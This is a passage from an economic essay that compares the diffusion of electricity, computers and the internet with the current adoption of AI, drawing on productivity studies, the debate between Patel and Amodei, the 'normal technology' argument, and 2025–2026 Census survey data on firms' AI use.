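| 1909 | 25% | 18% a year | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | 53% | 8% a year | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | 78% | 4% a year | 5.6% a year |

Electricity spread through American factories quickly and almost completely, but never at a constant exponential rate. The growth rate of the electric share roughly halved every decade, as it would on a logistic curve. The 100 percent limit on any share was not the only reason for the slowdown, because growth in the total horsepower of electric motors, which has no such limit, also slowed, from 25 percent a year in the 1900s to 8 percent in the 1920s.

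The early figures would have been a poor guide to the ceiling. A logistic curve fitted to the electric share in 1889 (about 0.3 percent), 1899 and 1909 levels off at 31 percent, which factories passed within a few years. A curve fitted to 1899, 1909 and 1919 levels off at 64 percent, but the share was 86 percent by 1939. Both estimates were too low, the same direction of error that Van Den Bulte and Lilien found in marketing data, where estimated ceilings tend to be just above the latest reading.

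Productivity followed a different path. In 1919 more than half of factory power was electric, yet output per hour was growing no faster than it had in the 1890s. Over the next ten years it rose by 72 percent, while the growth rate of adoption was at its lowest. David and Wright find a similar jump when they fit trends to the annual figures, from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–1929, so it is not an accident of comparing two unusual years.

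The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. From the first factory motor in 1883 to 1919 is 36 years. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, start the electric era in 1894, when they estimate that electricity supplied 1 percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. That makes the delay about 25 years. There was hardly any delay after the spread of unit drive, which became the usual method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Nobody collected statistics on which method factories used, so Devine dates the change from indirect evidence, such as engineers' debates and textbooks. If he is right, the electric share of horsepower was a misleading measure, because it counted a motor turning an old line shaft the same as a motor that had made the shaft unnecessary.

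Electricity spread across industries in a more orderly way. Printing, clothing and textiles adopted electric motors early because they needed cleanliness and steady speeds. Jovanovic and Rousseau show that the other industries followed, and that the heaviest users of electricity in 1889 generally still led in 1954. The spread beyond the first sectors, one sign of a genuine wave of adoption, was clear long before the payoff.

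### Why factories waited

Some of the equipment that factory owners needed was not yet for sale. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, so an owner who wanted motors usually had to pay for a generating plant too. By 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of the capacity.

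Many manufacturers had working steam engines and shafts that were already paid for, and few would scrap them early. A firm putting up a new building could design it around electric motors and purchased electricity from the start. David and Wright think adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked.

Skill and imagination also mattered. Until the 1890s, most manufacturers saw electricity only as a way to bring power to the factory. The gains from unit drive depended on redesigning the work. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free, and Devine treats this help as part of what the utilities were selling.

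For a rough estimate of the effect of old plant alone, suppose that a factory lasts 30 years, that owners install unit drive only when they rebuild, and that each rebuilt factory produces 30 percent more per hour, the top of Crocker's range. One factory in 30 would convert each year, and average output per hour would rise steadily by an extra 1 percent a year from the beginning. Instead, growth stayed unchanged for 30 years and then surged, so something must also have made owners convert faster in the 1920s.

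David and Wright suggest that cheaper electricity, new buildings and higher wages together brought on the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Real electricity prices fell substantially after 1914–1917 as large regional utilities took over from small local plants. Firms invested heavily in new buildings during the 1920s. Labour also became more expensive, as the war interrupted mass immigration from Europe and new laws then ended it. After 1920, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to produce more with fewer people at a time when they were already building. The surge reached 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

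### The computer age and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth in the United States had slowed since the early 1970s, even though companies had been buying many computers. This became known as the *productivity paradox*. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same remark about electricity.

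Part of the paradox arose because computers still did only a small share of the work done by business equipment. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and other office machines accounted for no more than 1.5 percent of that work in the United States in 1979, about 5 percent in 1985 and nearly 14 percent in 1990. Machines with a 5 percent share can be visible in every office and still have little effect on national output. When Solow wrote, computers had got about as far as electric motors had in factories by the first years of the twentieth century.

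Computers seem to have spread even more slowly than electricity did. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the computer era from 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor, and measure the spread of computers by the share of business capital made up of computers and software. That share was still accelerating in the late 1990s, whereas electricity's rise had long since begun to slow by the same stage. Computers also spread less evenly across industries, and some industries had hardly begun to adopt them by 1985.

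This slow pace is surprising given how far prices fell. Relative to consumer prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 during the twentieth century. The price of computing, adjusted for quality, fell by a factor of about 10,000 in the 40 years after 1960, which is roughly 21 percent a year, or a halving every three years. Few technologies have come closer to sustained exponential improvement, yet American households took up personal computers no faster than they had taken up electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the main barrier was the cost of learning to use a computer. They add that a rapidly falling price can itself delay adoption, because it gives buyers a reason to wait for a cheaper machine.

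For several decades, the capability of computers per dollar grew exponentially while their use grew much more slowly. This matters for the argument that use follows capability, because rapid improvement alone didn't bring rapid adoption in the case that most resembles AI. AI may, however, differ from computers in what people need to do to use it.

Productivity growth in the United States picked up in the mid-1990s, and by 2005 Jovanovic and Rousseau thought the effect of computers was finally visible in the productivity figures. Counting from 1971, the delay was about 25 years, much the same as the delay for electricity when counted from their starting date.

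### What users had to invent for themselves

*Complementary investment* is economists' term for the other things a firm must pay for before a technology works well. For electricity in factories, this meant new buildings and layouts. For computers, it meant software, training, reorganized departments and changes in who made which decisions.

In *Technical Progress and Co-Invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied how American organizations moved from mainframes, the large central computers of the time, to networks of smaller machines. The new hardware was cheaper, but a firm could not just move its payroll or order system across. It had to work out new software and procedures for its own business, which Bresnahan and Greenstein called *co-invention*. Organizations with large, complicated systems had the most computing work to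 do, but they tended to switch later than those with simple needs. Unlike hardware, co-invention does not get cheaper every year, because it mostly consists of skilled people's time.

Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for the same effect in firms' results in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They matched a survey of how several hundred large American firms organized their work in the mid-1990s with data on the computers those firms owned. Firms with more computers also tended to give employees and teams more say in decisions and hire better-educated staff. The link between computers and higher output was much stronger in firms that had made these changes than in firms that had not. Good management might explain some of this, because a well-run company may buy more computers, hire better people and produce more even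 if combining these things adds little.

*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) comes closest to measuring the delay directly. It followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared the growth of each firm's computer stock with the growth of its output. Over one-year periods, computers added about as much to output as would be expected from an ordinary investment of the same cost. Over five- to seven-year periods, their contribution was up to five times as large.

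The length of the period matters because firms, which can use a better lathe right away, may take years to reorganize around a new computer system. Suppose a firm installs a new ordering system in 1988 and finishes reorganizing its warehouses around it in 1993. Comparing 1988 with 1989 captures only the effect of the system, while comparing 1988 with 1994 also captures the effect of the reorganization. The larger figure therefore does not mean that computers alone were five times as profitable as other equipment, because it includes the gains from reorganization but not its cost.

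Measurement error might also help explain why longer periods give larger estimates. Figures on a firm's computers contain errors, which push the estimated effect towards zero. This bias is weaker over seven years than over one, because the true change is larger relative to the errors. Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought that complementary investment explained most of the rise in the estimates, and the survey evidence on organization supports them, but some of it could come from the weaker bias.

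### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts the statistics. Government statisticians count a new server as an investment, and so as part of the country's output. If a firm's own staff spend a year redesigning its procedures, statisticians count their hours but usually not what they produced. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model this error in *The Productivity J-Curve* and show that it changes direction over time.

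A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, and sells $10 million of goods a year, or $50 per hour worked. For two years, ten of the workers leave their normal jobs to redesign the firm's procedures around a new technology. Suppose each year's redesign is worth $1 million, the same as the goods those workers would have made. In the third year, all 100 workers are back in production and sales reach $11 million.

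| Year | Workers making goods | Recorded output | Unrecorded output (new procedures) | Recorded output per hour | True output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10m | none | $50 | $50 |
| 1 | 90 | $9m | $1m | $45 | $50 |
| 2 | 90 | $9m | $1m | $45 | $50 |
| 3 | 100 | $11m | none | $55 | $55 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year, although the workers are as productive as before. In the third year, recorded productivity rises by 22 percent, but the true increase is 10 percent. Part of that 10 percent is a return on the $2 million the firm had put into its new procedures. A statistician who does not know about this investment will credit the whole increase to better technology. On a chart, recorded productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, in the shape of a J.

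Although the dip is partly an illusion, the firm in the example really does have nothing extra to sell for two years. The dip also doesn't prove that a payoff is coming. If the firm had abandoned the project after the first year, or designed bad procedures, its recorded productivity would have dipped in the same way and then only recovered to its earlier level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the error in measured growth disappears in the long run, even though the hidden investment continues. If the firm later keeps five workers permanently on improving its procedures, recorded output is a little too low every year, but the growth rate is right. The J comes from a change in the amount of hidden investment.

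Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market values to estimate hidden investment. If market value exceeds recorded assets by more at companies with more computers, the gap may reflect training and procedures not recorded as assets. They calculate that, after adjusting for hidden investment, total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including capital and labour) in the United States was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures understated annual productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates.

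The correction is useful but modest, and it depends on share prices. The method treats the excess of a company's market value over its recorded assets as a measure of useful hidden investment. Some of that excess may come from investors' enthusiasm or from market power, which lets a company charge more without producing more. The assumption is weakest during a boom in technology shares, when interest in the estimate is greatest.

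### Disputes over the electrical analogy

Historians agree that productivity in American factories surged in the 1920s, but they disagree about how much electricity contributed. Output per hour rose by 72 percent that decade. If the earlier trend of 1.3 percent a year had continued, and every factory had also gained Crocker's 30 percent from unit drive during the decade, the rise would have been about 48 percent. Many factories had converted earlier or had not yet converted, so unit drive probably contributed less than this calculation assumes. David estimated in 1990 that the growth of motor capacity accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity.

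Several other changes may explain the rest. Ford opened up its assembly-line methods to other manufacturers, who copied them widely in the 1920s. Devine mentions the historian Alfred Chandler, who described how large companies run by salaried managers learned in the same years to coordinate the flow of goods and keep smaller stocks. In the early 1920s Ford cut the time from ore at the mine to a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors helped with much of this but did not cause all of it.

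A *general purpose technology* is one that spreads to most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. In theory, such a technology eventually brings a surge in productivity. The strongest challenge to this theory comes from Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, which compares electricity use per worker with manufacturing productivity in five countries before the Second World War. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all electrified along similar paths, some way behind the United States, but their productivity did not move together. Productivity growth sped up in Britain and Japan between the wars. In France it was fast in the 1920s and stopped in the 1930s. In Germany it rose from 2.1 percent a year before 1913 to 2.8 percent in 1925–1938, too small a change to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

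The study also compares 108 British manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935. If electricity drove productivity growth, industries that greatly increased their electricity use per worker should have raised output per worker most. The correlation was only 0.22, so differences in the growth of electricity use account for about 5 percent of the differences in productivity growth. A rougher estimate that also allows for capital gives a correlation of 0.39.

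The British test covers only five years, however, so it would miss a delayed effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results suggest that short comparisons can miss most of the contribution of a technology that requires reorganization. Britain's electricity use per worker in the mid-1930s was about the same as America's in 1920, so if Britain had followed the American timetable, its productivity surge would have been just beginning when the data end. But British productivity growth had already sped up in the 1920s, when the country's factories used far less electricity, and the theory can't explain such an early acceleration. David and Wright's explanation is that countries that follow a pioneer can skip its mistakes and adopt a mature technology quickly. Ristuccia and Solomou reply that Britain's factories still used far less electricity per worker than America's at the end of the 1930s, partly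 because British manufacturers paid about 50 percent more for power.

Poor statistics might explain some of the American delay. If factory owners spent the 1910s redesigning their plants, recorded productivity growth is too low for that decade and too high for the 1920s, as the J-curve predicts. Output per hour rose by an average of 3.3 percent a year from 1909 to 1929. For growth to have been even, true output in 1919 would have to be about 24 percent above the recorded amount, which means almost a fifth of everything manufacturing produced that year was unrecorded redesign. That seems far too much for a year when most of the obstacles to unit drive had only just begun to disappear, so mismeasurement probably exaggerated a real jump in growth in the 1920s.

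Reorganization is the hardest cause to isolate. In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) describe the long delay as a paradox for the standard model of economic growth. They report that historians usually attribute it to slow adoption combined with learning inside plants after adoption. If factories were mostly waiting for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out, a technology that needs neither could pay off much sooner. If they were mostly learning how to organize work around motors, firms will face a similar delay with any technology that changes how people work. David and Wright lean towards old plant and the wait for cheap power as causes of the slow spread, but they also say that changes in how firms define jobs and products take time.

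The choice of examples also suffers from the success bias that Lilien and colleagues warn of in sales forecasts. Electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded, so their history can show that productivity may surge after a flat period, but not how often it does.

David and Wright were also wary of their own comparison. In 1999 they found that computers had spread through American business at almost exactly the rate at which secondary motors, their stand-in for unit drive, had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914. They thought the match was more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same causes. In their view, the history of the electric motor justified patience with computers, but not a forecast that productivity would surge or that adoption would follow the same curve, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

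## The internet, and whether AI must follow the older pattern

The internet moved into American workplaces much faster than the motors and computers that David and Wright compared. By the end of 2000, when the commercial internet was less than ten years old, most large workplaces already had it. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) examined what those workplaces were using it for.

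### The internet at work in 2000

Their data came from Harte Hanks, a market research company that interviewed businesses about their technology and sold the answers to suppliers. They used records on 86,879 establishments (single sites such as a factory, office or shop) with 100 or more employees. The sample covered just under half of all American establishments of that size and about a third of all employment. The economists left out government and nonprofit sites, weighted the rest to match the national mix, and adjusted the older interviews to estimate what each site would have answered in late 2000.

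They distinguished two layers of use. *Participation* meant basic access, enough for email and web browsing. *Enhancement* meant that a site had committed to at least two projects that used the internet in operations such as purchasing, customer service or technical support. An insurer whose staff only sent emails was participating. It might have counted as enhancing if it also bought its supplies and answered its customers online.

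Participation had reached 88.6 percent of establishments and enhancement 12.6 percent. Including "experimenters", sites with only slight enhancement, raises the second figure to 23.2 percent. The economists knew of no earlier major technology, including electricity, the telephone and the car, that had reached so many industries so soon after its introduction.

Forman and colleagues attribute the gap to the cost of co-invention, the work of fitting a technology to one's own business, which Bresnahan and Greenstein had studied in computing. Email needed very little co-invention. Buying or selling online needed more, because it raised security and privacy problems and usually required new procedures. Basic access had passed 90 percent in all but four broad industries, but enhancement ranged from about 27 percent in media, telecommunications and data processing to under 6 percent in restaurants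 and passenger transport. The leading industries were mostly those that had led in computing around 1980. The main exceptions were industries such as wholesale trade, where the internet made it much easier to coordinate deliveries.

In 2001, the share with basic internet access could grow by no more than another 13 percent, while the share with enhancement could still grow eightfold. An analyst who looked only at basic access would have thought the internet's spread was nearly over. So breadth of use can be almost complete when depth has barely begun. The study covers a single date, so it cannot show whether enhancement was growing exponentially. Where to draw the line between the two layers was a choice, but a gap this large does not depend much on that choice.

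### How long technologies take to arrive

The internet continued a long trend toward faster adoption. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships to the internet. They found an average *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and the start of its use in a country, of 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn used the shape of each country's curve to estimate when it adopted a technology. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably started late. The working version of their paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives the example of steam and motor ships. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the curves imply that the United States adopted the technology in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria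 in 1959. The method is rough. Comin and Hobijn dropped nearly a third of the 1,278 curves because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

Newer technologies reached countries sooner after being invented. On average, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter, and the lag shrank at about the same pace before and after 1950. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. Comin and Hobijn remark that "this trend cannot go on forever", and it may already be close to its limit. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the data to 31 technologies and put the average lag at six years for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. If the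 lag had kept shrinking by 4.3 years a decade from the internet's six, it would have reached zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s.

Over 200 years, poor countries came to adopt new technologies sooner after rich countries did, but they fell further behind in how intensively they used them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found this pattern across 25 technologies. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. In the paper's model, the timing of adoption explains much of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use explains the gap in the twentieth.

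The internet fits this pattern. Fink and colleagues estimate that it reached countries 43 years sooner after its invention than electricity did, yet developing economies use it about 44 percent as intensively as advanced ones, compared with 46 percent for electricity. They see a reversal in the newest technologies, with developing economies ahead on 4G. But their data for mobile networks count the people who live within range of a signal, which measures access and not how much people use the networks.

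This research also suggests a fourth shape for the curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. Comin and his co-authors instead fit a curve to the total amount of use, such as kilowatt-hours or phone lines. Leaving aside the effect of a country's income, it has

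growth rate of use = g + b / (years since arrival)

where g is a steady long-run rate and b sets the strength of the early burst. If g is 2 percent and b is 1, use grows at a rate of 22 percent in year five, 12 percent in year ten and 4 percent in year 50. The growth rate falls steeply, as on a logistic curve, but it settles at g instead of zero, so use keeps growing exponentially at a slow pace. Total AI use could therefore slow sharply without being anywhere near a ceiling.

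Differences between countries come partly from incomes, taxes and roads, so they are an imperfect guide to differences between firms in one rich country. Still, the delay before a technology arrives in a country has shrunk more than any other part of diffusion, and for AI it has nearly vanished. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, anyone with a browser in a country the company served could use it. It is still unclear how long firms will take to use it deeply.

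### The case that AI is different

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with the spread of earlier technologies, from electricity to the internet, among American households, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Technologies have been arriving faster for two centuries, so AI should spread faster than the internet did even if it follows the older pattern. The argument that AI will leave that pattern altogether needs stronger premises, and there are four main ones.

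**AI is easier to take on than an employee.** The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in a February 2026 interview with Amodei, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. Firms hire people all the time, he said, although hiring is a hassle, and pay more than $50 trillion in wages. An AI can read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and its copies can share what each one learns. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but once a firm has vetted an AI model, it can use as many copies as it likes. On this argument, if AI could do the jobs, firms should adopt it faster than they hire people.

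Patel concludes that AI cannot yet do the jobs. He said he had spent years trying to build AI tools for his own podcast, and that on tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, a model might do a "seven-out-of-ten job" but did not improve with feedback the way an employee would. His argument supports a conditional forecast, in which little changes while the models fall short and most firms adopt quickly once they are good enough. It does not support the claim that AI is already spreading rapidly through workplaces. The forecast is an extreme form of the threshold account of S-curves, in which firms face low and similar costs and a single better model could lead most of them to adopt.

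The comparison with hiring leaves some things out. Firms have contracts, managers and insurance for employees, and long experience of deciding who is responsible when one makes a mistake. An AI can read files in minutes, but someone must first give it access. And if a vetted model has a flaw, every copy has it, whereas 50 clerks rarely all make the same error at once.

**AI can do its own installation.** This is the sharpest break with the history of computers. Co-invention slowed the spread of computers because skilled people's time did not get cheaper, and electric motors could not redesign the factories they went into. An AI that can write the software connecting it to a firm's payroll or order system would make co-invention cheaper with every new model.

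The evidence on this premise is mixed. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of task. Kapoor and Narayanan also report in the newsletter that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

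Reliability matters a great deal for installation because it has many steps. If connecting an AI to a firm's systems takes 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it gets every step right only about two thirds of the time. In the other third, someone who understands the system has to find the faulty step. AI companies still supply such people. OpenAI sends engineers to work at customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, much as Detroit Edison once sent its own engineers to factories.

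**New firms can be built around AI.** A firm founded in 2026 has no old software, settled procedures or departments to merge, the equivalents of the old factories that slowed electrification. Competition from such firms could also force older ones to change, creating the sudden, common pressure to adopt AI that has so far been missing. But new firms alone would spread AI slowly. If the firms founded each year employed 2 percent of the workforce and all built on AI from the start, they would together employ about 10 percent of workers after five years, unless they grew much faster than older firms.

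Each new model raises the ceiling, which can make growth speed up again, as in the earlier example of reliable agents. A firm that already pays for AI can also get a better model without buying or installing anything, which was never true of motors and seldom true of computers. But computers improved rapidly without being adopted rapidly, so a better product is not enough by itself. The effect on adoption also depends on how much of the remaining cost lies in the parts that a better model can take over.

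### Amodei's answer

Amodei, who has as much reason as anyone to predict rapid adoption, rejected the idea that diffusion was an excuse. He told Patel that he sees two fast exponentials, one in model capability and a second, which follows from the first, in the spread of models through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Although a developer can set it up easily, he said that individual developers and young startups adopt a new product many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers have to review the purchase, the tool has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to give thousands of employees access. Its leaders, who are further from the technology, have to work out why spending $50 million makes sense, explain it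 to the people two levels below them, and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Some companies want the product so much that they cut their usual purchasing procedures short.

He made a similar point about installation. An old program that checks software before release may need rewriting. The model can do that, but only after a person notices the problem and tells it to.

Amodei's spending plans suggest that he means this. He thought AI systems at the level of Nobel laureates might be one or two years away, but said the trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one, two or possibly five years later. So he would not buy the computing power Anthropic would need if its revenue kept growing tenfold a year. If he bought it and the growth came a year late, he said, the company would go bankrupt. He also mentioned that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. The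 vaccine rollout is a better comparison for AI at work than the spread of the virus, because people had to make the vaccine, approve it and choose to take it.

He sells the product and talks to customers who want it, so he may underestimate the delay at firms that don't seek it out. His estimate is still the most specific from either side. For programming, where AI is strongest, he puts the delay between startups and large companies at "many months", which is far longer than Shumer's three weeks but far shorter than the decades that factories took.

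### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for a slower path in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they group it with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early use by individuals, and adaptation by organizations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second, but has less effect on how fast a hospital changes its procedures. According to the magazine *Prospect*, the essay's examples include AI tools for predicting sepsis, which often fail in real hospitals, and self-driving cars, which took longer than expected because so many unusual situations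 arise on the road. In slides for a World Bank conference, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, sums up the claim as "adoption happens at human speed". He notes that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The internet in 2000 also had many users but assisted only a small share of work hours.

In September 2025 the two published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which disputes the claim of record-breaking adoption on the grounds that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but access doesn't show how many people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on any given day. The guide also notes that most doctors say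 they use AI, but that this includes software that types up dictated notes. The share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024.

Evidence from the thinking models also counts against the slow view. The guide itself reports that their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model for each question automatically. A menu that few people opened had caused part of what looked like a slow human habit, and OpenAI removed that obstacle in a single release. One of the main uncertainties in this debate is how many other delays a product change could remove as quickly.

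Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies as a bias, but in the guide they say they were wrong. People adopting the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections faster. With AI, new capabilities reach everyone at once, and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster.

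Their other concession is harder to reconcile with their argument. They write in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model helps to build a better one. But their main claim is that the limits come from organizations and laws, and that better technical design cannot remove them. If that were entirely true, self-improvement would make little difference to the pace. The footnote makes sense only if AI can overcome some of the limits.

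The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), thinks the view of AI as a normal technology fits much of the evidence so far, with average economic growth and American unemployment under 5 percent. He then sets out the opposing case, that self-improving AI has no precedent because cars never redesigned themselves. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier ones. This is a fair criticism of the logic, because exponential growth also starts slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most of the reply concerns safety policy, but on jobs they kept their position that products, workflows and regulation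 hold back the economic effects.

### What present evidence can test

Some of the disagreement cannot be resolved yet. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. Ordinary growth and employment figures cannot resolve it either, because four years after ChatGPT they would look much the same whether a sudden change was coming or a delay of several decades had just begun. The four premises about what makes AI different are easier to check.

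| Premise | What should happen if it is true | Can current evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easier to take on than an employee | Firms hand over whole jobs soon after a model can do them | Only where AI comes close to doing a whole job |
| AI can do its own installation | Each new system takes fewer engineers and less time | Partly, because few firms publish these figures |
| New firms can be built around AI | Young firms use it more deeply and take business from older ones | Yes, by comparing firms of different ages |
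| Each new model raises the ceiling | The growth rate of use rises after major releases | Yes, if price changes and survey changes do not blur it |

Programming is the best test of the first premise, because it is where AI comes closest to doing whole jobs. If large software departments still lag startups by many months with tools this capable, Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out a real obstacle. If the lag shrinks with each generation of tools, he is closer to right.

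A simple indicator for the second premise is the number of people that AI companies and consultants send to install their products. If sales grow much faster than these teams, AI is probably taking over some of the installation work. Growing teams are harder to interpret, since a company might hire more engineers only because it has won more customers.

Narayanan's figure for the share of work hours in which people use AI, 0.5 to 3.5 percent, offers the most direct check on the slow view. If that share doubled every year, AI use would fill all working hours within five years from the top of the range and eight from the bottom. Exponential growth in depth would therefore show up within two or three yearly measurements, long before anyone could know whether AI's full effects will take decades.

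## What surveys of firms and workers show

Growth rates can distinguish the curves only if surveys repeatedly ask comparable people the same question. The US Census Bureau has asked American firms about AI since September 2023. A group of economists has surveyed American workers about it every few months since August 2024, and European statistical offices survey firms once a year. Their headline figures differ widely, with US estimates for late 2025 alone ranging from 18 to 78 percent.

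### The Census Bureau's count

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) samples about 1.2 million businesses to represent all American employers outside farming (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The Bureau splits them into six panels and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business reports once every 12 weeks for a year. The headline rate is a share of firms, so a florist with two employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000.

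Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow phrase to capture serious use and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the first result, from September 2023, as 3.7 percent. The think tank EIG puts the share at 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 and 10 percent in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3 percent.

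The growth rates in this table come from those figures and from Allen's Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), which gives the growth in the last year the old question was asked.

| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Share of firms using AI | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2024 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% to about 5.7% | 55% a year |
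| September 2024 to September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 5.7% to 9.6% | 68% a year |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Any business function | 17.3% to 19.8% | 38% a year |
| April to early October 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% to 24.6% | 60% a year |

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) dates the 19.8 percent figure to May 3, when the Bureau finished collecting answers, but the answers cover the two weeks ending April 19.

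Single surveys are noisy because about 20,000 businesses answer each one, so chance alone can move the result by half a point or more, and because each panel consists of different firms. Averaging six consecutive surveys removes the differences between panels, since six surveys cover every panel once. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists all the results. The average calculated from its table was 17.9 percent in the 12 weeks to late January 2026, then 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent in the next three 12-week periods, the last of which ended on October 4. The share therefore grew by 6, 10 and 12 percent from one period to the next, equivalent to yearly rates of about 28, 51 and 64 percent.

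Growth in the share of firms using AI sped up during 2026, by more than sampling error would easily explain. That fits neither steady exponential growth nor a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. The Census Bureau kept the wording of its question the same throughout those 48 weeks, so a change in wording was not the cause. Two plausible reasons are better AI products and adoption by more very small firms. Between December and May, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, and less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer employees used AI. By October, the average for those smallest firms was 23.3 percent. They make up about 57 percent of American firms, so they affect the national rate far more than large corporations do.

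Even at its fastest, growth was slow compared with an epidemic. At 12 percent every 12 weeks, the share of firms using AI doubles in about 17 months. It would reach 90 percent in the spring of 2029 only if growth did not slow before then.

### A retreat that did not happen

In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. It used BTOS data, averaged over six surveys. The share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI had fallen from a peak of about 14 percent in July to about 12 percent by August. This looked like the start of a plateau to people who expected one.

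The programmer Simon Willison updated the chart a year later. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 30 percent of these large firms used AI in February 2026 and about 41 percent in October, both measured with the wider question. The 12 and 30 percent figures are not comparable because they come from different wordings, but the February and October figures share the same wording and show that use increased.

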